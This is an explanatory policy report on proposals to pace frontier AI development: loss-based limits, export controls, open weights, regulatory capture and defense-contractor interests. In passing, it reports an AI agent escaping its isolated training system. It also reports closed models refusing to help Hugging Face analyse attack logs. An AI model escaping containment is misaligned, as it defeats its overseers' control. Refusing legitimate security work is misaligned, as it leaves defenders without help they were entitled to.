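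Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the November proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal concerns developers more than governments and did not include a treaty. Altman had come closer to proposing one in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, but such standards can be binding or voluntary.

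OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

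In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the best guide to what will follow. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would reveal its progress to competitors. The Rupture Brief reported that the loss on a collection of OpenAI's code that the models had not seen in training fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expected the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in monitoring their models.

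Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's figures in return, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

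A limit on loss could therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. He also argued that companies could easily game the measure. They currently cannot compare scores, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan still wanted to work on shared measures, and suggested embedded evaluators and independent testers as checks.

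These objections would matter even more in a treaty. The United States and China would need to agree on a test text and keep it secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. Inspectors would also need to know that a company had given them its best model. A limit on training compute avoids both problems but becomes less effective as methods improve. A workable agreement would probably have to combine several measures, which would give companies many technical details to dispute in the negotiations and again in Congress.

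### Where six companies stand

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have said the most about pacing, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call in September. But a company that backs a slowdown does not necessarily support a treaty, and none of the six companies below appears to have asked for a specific binding agreement between the United States and China. "None known" in the table marks companies that do not appear to have taken a public position. The entries for xAI, which some outlets now call SpaceXAI, mostly record Musk's statements.

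| Company | US-China agreement | Mandatory domestic rules | Export controls on chips | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026: wants coordination with China if possible. December 2026: Amodei would back a verifiable global freeze that included China | June and November 2026: wants them | December 2025 and November 2026: wants them tighter | July 2026: says it has never sought a ban |
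| OpenAI | None known on a bilateral deal. September 2026: wants shared standards among countries | May 2023: asked Congress for licensing. March 2025: preferred a voluntary federal partnership | March 2025: wanted to keep China out and sell more to allies | August 2025: released two |
| Google DeepMind | None known on a bilateral deal. February 2025: Hassabis wanted an international monitoring body | March 2025: Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models | March 2025: Google said the rules then planned would burden American cloud companies | Has released its Gemma models since February 2024 |
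| Microsoft | None known | May 2023: proposed licences for the most capable models | February 2025: wanted fewer limits on sales to allies. November 2025: backed a bill to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones | April 2024: released Phi-3 |
| Meta | None known | 2024: opposed California's SB 1047 | None known | July 2024: called them the way forward. July 2025: promised more care about which to release |
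| xAI | None known for the company. July 2023: Musk said China was interested in a cooperative framework | August 2024: Musk supported SB 1047 | None known | August 2025: released Grok 2.5 |

Many of these entries are more than a year old, and AI has changed enough since then that some companies may have changed their minds. The March 2025 positions come from comments that OpenAI and Google sent the White House on its planned AI Action Plan. The administration had just made clear that it wanted less regulation, so the companies had reason to ask for policies it might accept.

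SB 1047, California's failed 2024 safety bill, is a better test of what developers do when a binding rule is close to becoming law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although Altman had asked Congress to require licensing a year earlier. OpenAI argued such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic won amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Support for regulation in principle therefore did not reliably predict support for this bill, and the same could happen with a treaty.

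Open weights could become a separate dispute. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or stop other people from training the model further, so a government cannot easily pace the model's later development. The Next Web noted that the employee letter came days after the same labs had "championed openness". Willison recorded that in the same period Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model) but denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models. A company could support international limits on training new models and still resist any treaty clause on publishing them.

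### Asking China to cooperate while denying it chips

Anthropic has made the clearest call for coordination with China, but it is also among the firmest supporters of export controls. In December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, argued for the controls before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which would also consider any AI treaty.

Chhabra (2025) argued in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China catch up. China had plenty of talent and was far ahead on electricity, having added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. It lagged meaningfully only in compute. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers probably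 made about a hundred times as many of them. These estimates imply that American designs supplied roughly 400 times as much new computing power. The figures rest on testimony from administration officials, who had an interest in showing that export controls worked, but even a much smaller gap would be a large advantage.

Chhabra made four recommendations: strict controls on chips, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese companies' remote use of American chips and models, and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI among allies. None involved an agreement with China. Chhabra believed the Chinese Communist Party did not want coexistence and sought dominance in the most critical technologies.

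The hearing was about competition, so the omission does not prove that Anthropic opposed talks with Beijing. Its public emphasis has since changed. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate on AI development, chips and safety standards, according to Ojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. By September he had added coordination with authoritarian governments, and in November he praised the new incident channel with China. He still wanted the United States to pursue that coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reported that he also endorsed three export-control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

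Supporters can defend this combination by arguing that the controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to be careful. They can also argue that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, since a country that is behind has more to gain from a limit on the leader. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, including in 1972, when Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile launchers.

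That precedent is imperfect, because both countries could already build all the missiles they needed, whereas chip controls affect how much AI China can train. Chinese negotiators might see a training limit added to those controls as a way to make their disadvantage permanent. The controls are useful in bargaining only if the United States might relax them in return. Amodei has not proposed that, but the MIRI draft does.

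Some export controls could still make an agreement easier to verify. The Chip Security bill would require a way to confirm where exported chips are, and inspectors would need similar information to find undeclared data centers. Anthropic and the safety groups could work together on tracking chips even while disagreeing about whether China should be able to buy them.

### Why a binding rule could pay

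A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the reduced risk. In a hypothetical market with two developers, suppose that one company's annual profit depends on both companies' choices as follows:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Company races | $8 billion | $4 billion |

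Whatever the rival does, the company earns $3 billion more by racing. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and earn $4 billion each. If both paced, they would earn $5 billion each, because they would spend less on training and have longer to profit from each model. A fine of more than $3 billion for racing would make pacing the better choice for both. Both companies would therefore gain from a rule that restricts them, provided it applied to them equally and a regulator enforced it.

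A third developer outside the rule could reverse this incentive. If the outsider raced and took the customers that the others gave up, the company would earn $1 billion under the rule and $4 billion without it, so the company would lobby against the rule. A treaty could solve the problem by making the outsider slow down too. Export controls could solve part of it by denying the outsider chips, and they do not require China's consent. The two policies are partial substitutes for an American developer, which may help explain why Anthropic supports both but has specified the controls in more detail.

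Companies cannot easily agree among themselves to delay better models. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint delay could be seen as such a restriction. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statute or treaty would give the companies legal protection and a way to hold one another to the agreement.

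The design of the rule would determine who benefits. A waiting period between models slows every developer and tends to preserve their order, which benefits the leader. Under a fixed ceiling, the leader would have to stop while its competitors caught up. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, so the company's executives are either accepting a commercial risk or expecting the ceiling to rise before it constrains them. Fixed compliance costs also burden small companies more, although the size thresholds in Anthropic's June plan would exempt most of them. Critics call such proposals regulatory capture, arguing that the companies are shaping rules to shut out rivals.

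Developers have other reasons to resist a strict limit. They sign contracts for chips and electricity years in advance and raise money on the promise of stronger models. A long halt could leave them with more computing capacity than they could profitably use, even if they kept selling their existing models. Pacing could leave the industry's business largely intact, which is a large part of how it differs from a halt like the one in the MIRI draft.

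Some companies have slowed development or turned away customers before any law required it. Constantin reported that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the isolated system in which it was training. Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership in 2025, and in November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. These actions make it harder to dismiss the calls for pacing as publicity, but they were short or limited, and the companies chose the terms themselves. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's proposal, has also helped fund a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that opposes candidates who favour stricter AI laws.

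Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's strategy more fundamentally. Amodei wants Anthropic to be among the leaders because other companies are then more likely to copy its safety practices, and he accepts that this also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence in exchange for safety standards that remain inadequate. An agreement that covered every developer would weaken the argument for staying among the leaders, since the law would require the safety practices that Anthropic hopes others will copy.

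## Venture investors, open-source advocates and chipmakers that oppose binding limits

Venture investors, open-source groups and chipmakers have fought domestic licences, limits on open-weight models and export controls. Few have said anything about a treaty, so their views on a binding international agreement must mostly be inferred from those disputes. It is fairly safe to infer that they would oppose a broad limit on training, which would combine most of the measures they have already fought.

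### Barriers to entry and the race with China

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI start-ups. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued against limits in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The essay uses the economist Bruce Yandle's account of Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe to the Baptists, and executives who want government protection from competition to the bootleggers. He expected the bootleggers to win. He also called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, and thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI.

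Suppose a licence to train a model costs $5 million in testing, security and legal fees. That would add 0.05% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% to those of a start-up that spends $50 million. If approval took six months, a start-up with enough cash for 18 months would spend a third of that time waiting.

A strict treaty could protect established companies even more. The MIRI draft would stop new large training runs but let companies keep selling existing models, so a newcomer could not legally train a competing model. However, the established companies would lose their future growth, which they presumably value more than their current sales.

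Sacks warned in June that the United States could lose the AI race to China if Washington regulated too much. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reported that he preferred one federal rulebook to a patchwork of state laws. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December that "America must win the global AI competition."

The argument that binding limits would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors is strongest against rules that apply only to American companies. An agreement that also bound China would remove much of that disadvantage if China complied, but national security analysts dispute that it would. Even if it did, opponents could still object that a fixed ceiling would let Chinese developers catch up.

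### Sacks's alternative to an approval system

Sacks was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. He said that because they were the frontier, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he rejected what they wanted in return, accusing them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

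Sacks did not seem to think a slowdown was necessary. In an interview that month he said "I think this is becoming a panic", quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His September advice therefore looks more like a challenge to the companies' sincerity than a plan for slowing AI. By the end of November Amodei had turned his proposals into principles for legislation, which Sacks called "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

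Sacks reportedly also prefers the White House accord to waiting for an international agreement. That view is known only second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than his own statements about domestic rules. It would fit them well, though, since someone who objects to an American agency approving models would probably object more to one that China helped to run.

Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product has to pay the people the product harms. This gives the company a reason to prevent accidents without an official deciding in advance what is safe. Courts can adapt to new kinds of harm, and a careful start-up does not have to wait for permission. Liability could work well for common and fairly small harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, if victims can prove what caused their injury.

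Liability works less well for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than its assets. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, the expected harm is *p* × *H*, but a company with assets *A* expects to pay only *p* × min(*H*, *A*). For example, a company worth $100 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage creates $5 billion of expected harm but expects to pay only $1 billion. Insurance could close part of the gap if insurers were willing to sell it. American courts would also struggle to collect from a Chinese developer.

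From December 9, Europe's product rules will apply strict liability to standalone software, so victims will not need to prove negligence. This will provide a test of liability for software. Europe is using liability alongside regulation, since its AI Act directly regulates the developers of the largest models. Amodei also wants both, which answers one of Sacks's September objections.

Sacks's advice on antitrust is harder to act on. If competitors agreed to delay their models, the Justice Department could say it did not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Companies could slow down separately without any legal risk, but each would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

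Voluntary audits are the other part of this approach. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines make the accord more concrete than it was in September, but they do not establish what would happen if an auditor found a serious problem and the company released the model anyway.

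### The open-weight objection

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter organised by Microsoft. The first signers included Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reported 235 signers by early August. Willison thought the letter was meant to discourage the government from limiting open models on safety grounds, a reasonable worry after officials had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

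The letter compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. A hospital or a small manufacturer can adapt an open model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. It can also keep its data on its own machines and avoid depending on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the model. Researchers can examine the weights for faults that a closed developer might miss or hide. If only a few closed models existed, a flaw in one of them could affect a large part of the economy.

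The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, considers open-source leadership necessary for fundamental research and for the American share of the AI market. Its supporters include Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and a research director at Nvidia. They want the country to train much stronger open models, so a low ceiling on training would defeat the campaign's purpose.

The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signers argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. The July attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when the company tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused because of their security rules, so it used open models on its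 own computers. The attack had come from OpenAI's closed models, so keeping weights private had not prevented it.

Amodei replied three days after the letter appeared, in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition in some uses, but he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He said a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly with common materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even if everything went well. He wanted developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed.

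The two sides may be right about different threats. A company can repair a software flaw within hours of its discovery, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast, so the evidence from Hugging Face has little bearing on biological threats. Because nobody can recall published weights, a cautious negotiator would want a fairly low threshold for restricting release. Open developers would bear most of the burden if that threshold proved lower than necessary.

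The signers also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. This is a serious objection to a US-only rule, since Chinese companies already release very capable open models, but a weaker one to a treaty that applies the same threshold in China. Such a treaty might help American developers of open models by limiting their strongest competitors.

A company can sign the letter and still support some limits. OpenAI and Google joined within days although most of their models are closed, and four months later OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own. Andreessen Horowitz's signature is better evidence of opposition to limits, because it matches what Marc Andreessen has argued for years.

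### What particular treaty terms would cost

The objections differ because treaty terms would affect these businesses differently. The entries below are inferences from how each group makes money, not positions it has announced.

| Treaty term | Start-ups and their investors | Open-weight developers | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Could not train a rival to existing frontier models, but could still build products on them | Could publish models below the cap | Would lose demand for training chips |
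| Licence to train the most capable models | Fixed costs and delay, unless small companies are exempt | Would have to pass safety tests that are hard to meet once users can alter a model | Little direct loss |
| Ban on publishing weights above a threshold | Would have to pay a closed developer or use weaker models | Could no longer release their best models | Fewer customers running models on their own chips |
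| Chip registry | Paperwork, and perhaps a move to a monitored facility | Same as for start-ups | Tracking costs, and some buyers might prefer untracked foreign chips |
| Ban on chip sales to countries outside the treaty | Perhaps more chips available at home | Same as for start-ups | Would lose those markets, but might regain China if it joined |

The first two rows matter especially to Nvidia. In September, Amodei considered two ways to slow frontier AI development: limiting the compute that developers use for capabilities research, or blocking models that became too capable for their safeguards. By November he preferred the second. The choice matters to investors because a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas a capability threshold would not, as the technology analyst Michael Parekh explained in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Nvidia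 would still lose sales if blocked models led developers to cancel new data centers.

A capability threshold could be worse for a start-up than a compute threshold, because a company can calculate its compute in advance but cannot be sure how capable a model will turn out. Investors would have to fund the training before they knew whether an agency would allow the result. Parekh described Amodei's plan as close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a company from training a model even without imminent danger.

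Open developers also have a reason to prefer a compute limit to a capability threshold. A threshold would hold their models at the same level every year, but under a compute limit their models would keep improving as training methods did, unless the treaty also restricted research, as the MIRI researchers' draft does. The MIRI researchers estimate that better methods make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ today.

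The MIRI draft would affect even small companies. A start-up with 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $2 million at 2025 prices, would have four times the limit for an undeclared cluster. It could rent computing time instead, as many start-ups already do, but it would have to accept monitoring of its work.

### Where the coalition divides over chips

These groups disagree most about selling chips to China. China accounted for about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13%, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and the US government has since tightened and loosened its export rules several times. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls encourage Chinese companies to build their own chips. A venture investor with no shares in Nvidia has less reason to care about those sales, and an American start-up might prefer the chips to stay in the United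 States.

Huang was more careful before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) lists three principles: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers, and open models should remain available. The first principle favours wide exports, while the second limits them. Huang did not ask for more sales to China, and said that "the U.S. government sets policy" and Nvidia's job was to comply.

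The hearing concerned the smuggling of Nvidia's chips, the company's sales to the Singapore firm Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

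Senators from both parties were hostile to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said of the route for advanced chips to China that "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. She also promised to fight for limits on AI development in the next Congress. Scott made no such promise and called AI a race that the country could not sit out, so a senator who opposes Nvidia on exports can still vote against a treaty.

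Nvidia's influence in the White House has held up better. Trump called Huang twice while Huang was briefly not chief executive, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. This influence could matter more than the hearing did, because the administration decides whether negotiations include chips.

Giving an international body a register of every chip would be a harder concession for Nvidia than tracking its own customers. In 2025 the company's security chief, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that chips should not have built-in controls that let someone disable them remotely. Huang has since told senators about Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia technology that helps detect smuggling, and acknowledged that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia now accepts some tracking, at least when it runs the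 system and shares the results with Washington.

A treaty could also bring Nvidia new business, but the company would probably lose more than it gained. Supervised sales between members, as in the MIRI draft, might let it sell legally to China again. But the agreement would stop most large training runs and possibly cap how many chips Nvidia could make.

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

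Critics on both the left and right say frontier developers want rules for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but noted that restricting open models might favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

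Critics on the left mostly want stronger government regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), in The New Republic, Timothy Noah called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf went further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He believed Amodei's concern was genuine, but argued that it came second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was still preparing to go public. He thought all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already used the testing and audits it wanted the government to require of others.

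Karpf's best argument is that the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies would, without government backing, resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. The bank supervisors Amodei cited as a model have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. If Anthropic's funders paid the evaluators well, the evaluators would lose their independence, and if the evaluators earned much less than Anthropic's staff, many would eventually apply for jobs there.

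Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as an example. Karpf sees the same weakness but wants public officials with the power to punish, whereas Sacks wants to rely on liability and the market. Amodei later moved towards Karpf's position with a November plan that would let the government block training runs.

Anthropic's main reply is that its proposals would spare small companies, because the thresholds in its June plan cover only large developers and large models. Lawfare noted that Amodei had repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for companies not at the frontier. He also opposed a ban on Chinese open models. He said such a ban would protect American companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

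These thresholds are good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it wants to slow its closest rivals. A company would cross the thresholds at about the time it became a serious competitor, and would then have to pay for compliance systems that Anthropic already had. A rule that phased in gradually, or placed heavier duties on the current leaders, would be harder to attribute to self-interest.

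The costs that AI companies accept voluntarily are another test of their motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts four months, a four-week delay uses up about a quarter of it. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model could therefore be expensive unless rivals also slow down. A binding rule would cost less because it would delay the rivals too. A company could prefer a binding rule because it sincerely wants safety or because it wants protection from competitors, so its choice between a voluntary delay and a binding one does not show which motive it has.

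Amodei acknowledged in September that his calls for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. Their timing is slight evidence against the charge. He asked the Senate for testing and tighter chip controls in July 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI, so he did not adopt these views after his company took the lead. However, an ambitious challenger can also benefit from rules. The most convincing evidence would come from a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, such as a fixed ceiling just above its best model. If Anthropic still supported the rule after losing its lead, its support would be hard to attribute to self-interest.

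The same tests should apply to the opponents. Axios observed in July that a company's business helped to predict its view of open weights, since Nvidia gains from every extra model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Andreessen Horowitz would lose money if its start-ups needed licences. Nvidia's support for open models costs it nothing. Supporting open models that ran equally well on a competitor's chips, or accepting lower sales for the sake of security, would be stronger evidence of principle.

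Knowing why a group supports a policy also doesn't establish whether the policy is good. In Andreessen's own example, bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but their profits were not evidence of whether alcohol was harmful. A senator who suspects Anthropic of self-interest could still support a limit and change its terms, for example by having the government appoint and fund the evaluators.

### Whether they would accept a narrow agreement

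Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and the leading open-source organisations do not appear to have endorsed any binding international agreement, even a narrow one. Nvidia came closest when it signed the White House accord, which is domestic and has no legal force.

The open-weights letter's signers accept "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and targeted legal measures against the unlawful copying of closed models. An agreement to report serious AI incidents would fit the standard of demonstrated harm, since it would deal with events that had already happened. It would also place little burden on most of these companies, provided they did not have to hand trade secrets to China.

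Joint testing of whether models can help people make biological weapons would be more contentious. Amodei wrote in July that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because it was in China's interest too. Open-source groups might accept such tests if they applied equally to closed models and exempted weaker ones. But they could reasonably ask who would set the passing standard, because a model that passed today might fail after someone else trained it further.

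Nvidia would probably not fight an agreement on testing or incident reporting very hard unless it required chips to be tracked or limited their sale. Andreessen Horowitz has more reason to resist early, because a testing agreement could create an agency whose powers later grow. The firm also helps fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's Greg Brockman has backed. Sacks might accept an agreement on incidents more easily than one on testing, since the administration he advises has already agreed to a channel for reporting them.

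## Defense contractors and national security think tanks

Senators voting on an AI agreement with China would ask whether it could weaken the United States in a war, and they would get much of their answer from defense contractors and national security think tanks. The contractors have large sums at stake in military AI but much less in frontier model training, which most proposed agreements would limit. Their opposition could therefore depend on whether an agreement also restricted military AI.

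### What the contractors sell

Older weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing and Northrop Grumman mainly sell aircraft, missiles and other large systems. They often work on cost-plus contracts, under which the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee. Palmer Luckey founded the drone maker Anduril in 2017 to work differently. He told the Hoover Institution in an interview (2026) that Anduril develops products with its own money and then sells them to the government. It put $900 million into an autonomous fighter jet, the Fury, and a factory to build it, and won an Air Force contract against Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop.

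A ban on autonomous weapons could hurt Anduril more than an older company with a similar aircraft on a cost-plus contract. The older company would lose future sales, but the government would already have paid for much of its development work. Anduril would have to absorb the loss of its own investment in the Fury aircraft. That investment equalled about a fifth of the company's expected revenue this year, which an interviewer put at about $4.3 billion.

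Anduril also makes Lattice, the software that runs its machines. Lattice combines radar and camera data, identifies targets and can direct a weapon at them if the human operator wants it to. Anduril's president, Christian Brose, described it in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, an interview with Douthat (2026). Much of Lattice has to run inside the drone, so its models are probably far smaller than those a limit on frontier training would cover.

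Palantir sells software that helps armies and intelligence agencies use their data. It builds other companies' models into its products and does not train frontier models itself, as Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) noted. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC in June that its Maven platform makes large language models "actually lethal and useful on the battlefield", according to the interview summary *Alex Karp* (2026).

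Palantir can apparently change AI suppliers without much trouble. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir reportedly still works with Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). A rule restraining a single developer would therefore have little effect on Palantir. A limit on every developer would matter more, because Palantir's products would stop benefiting from better models.

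The entries below are inferences from what these companies sell.

| Treaty term | Older weapons makers | Anduril | Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Little direct effect | Little direct effect if its own models are small | Could keep using existing models but would wait longer for better ones |
| Ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human | Would lose some products, but most sales would continue | Could lose a large part of its planned business | Would have to remove or change some targeting functions |
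| Human approval of every strike | Modest design changes | Drones would need a working radio link, which an enemy can jam | Little change where an officer already approves each target |
| Foreign inspection of data centers | Risk to classified work | Risk to classified work | Risk to classified work and to customers' data |

### What their executives have said

Palantir's leaders have openly attacked the campaign to slow AI. Karp opposed Amodei's September proposal, according to a brief summary in Zazoom's *Scontro Palantir-Anthropic cosa c’è dietro le quinte fra i dem* (2026). That month Sankar published an essay, summarised in Kanchwala's *'Attempted Coup'* (2026), blaming the alarm about AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety research. He accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.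 In July he had described the threat to American prosperity from AI as "suicide, not homicide" (*Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat*, 2026). He was more worried about power shortages and local opposition to data centers than about China.

Karp's own objection is more conditional. In March he reportedly said he would favour a pause if the United States had no adversaries, though the account on gentic.news is thin. In a co-written manifesto, he similarly argued that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about whether to build weapons, as Fortune (2026) reported in April.

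A verified agreement that also restrained China would answer part of this objection. But Karp's stated condition was having no adversaries, and China would still be one after signing. Sankar would still object even if China complied fully, because he distrusts the people asking for limits. Neither man's remarks are a position on a particular treaty, but they suggest that Palantir would probably oppose a broad one.

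Anduril's executives have spoken mostly about autonomous weapons, which governments are negotiating separately. In March 2026 governments met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to strengthen it, arguing that such weapons would have difficulty distinguishing civilians from combatants and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for their mistakes. The convention works by consensus, so the United States can block a text without a Senate vote.

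Brose told Douthat that banning the technology outright was "not a sophisticated position". He thinks the existing laws of war and military doctrine can govern it. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but, as Brose pointed out, does not forbid a weapon that can attack without a human decision. He expects the military to apply a much higher standard to a machine that hunts targets than to one that shoots down incoming missiles, where a human may be too slow to save lives. Luckey argued in 2025 that Western countries would have "no moral high ground" if they stalled autonomous weapons, according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*.

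These statements are clear evidence against a total ban, but Brose's distinction is compatible with some regulation. A treaty could require human approval for attacks on people while allowing automatic missile defence. Anduril sells both attack and missile defence systems, so it might tolerate such a rule more easily than a company that made only attack drones.

Luckey and Brose have also said that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Luckey made the argument during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in March (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Brose applied it to weapons sales, saying that Anduril cannot sell weapons to the Pentagon and then forbid it to share them with Israel or Taiwan. By the same principle, Anduril would have to respect a treaty if the president and the Senate accepted it, though the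 company could still lobby against the treaty before then.

Revenue is the best available guide to the older weapons makers' position, though it is weaker evidence than a statement. Most of their products would sell just as well under a ceiling on AI training. A slowdown in AI could even help them, since newer companies present cheap autonomous systems as an alternative to some of what they make. They would probably lobby only on two provisions, foreign access to classified sites and a ban on autonomous weapons. Trade associations such as the National Defense Industrial Association represent many kinds of contractor, so they would probably also concentrate on classified work, where their members share an interest.

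### What a military exemption would buy and cost

Exempting military AI would be the simplest way to reduce opposition from contractors. The European Union's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Karp makes a similar distinction in an interview that Fortune (2026) published in March, favouring limits on domestic uses of AI but treating the Pentagon's use separately.

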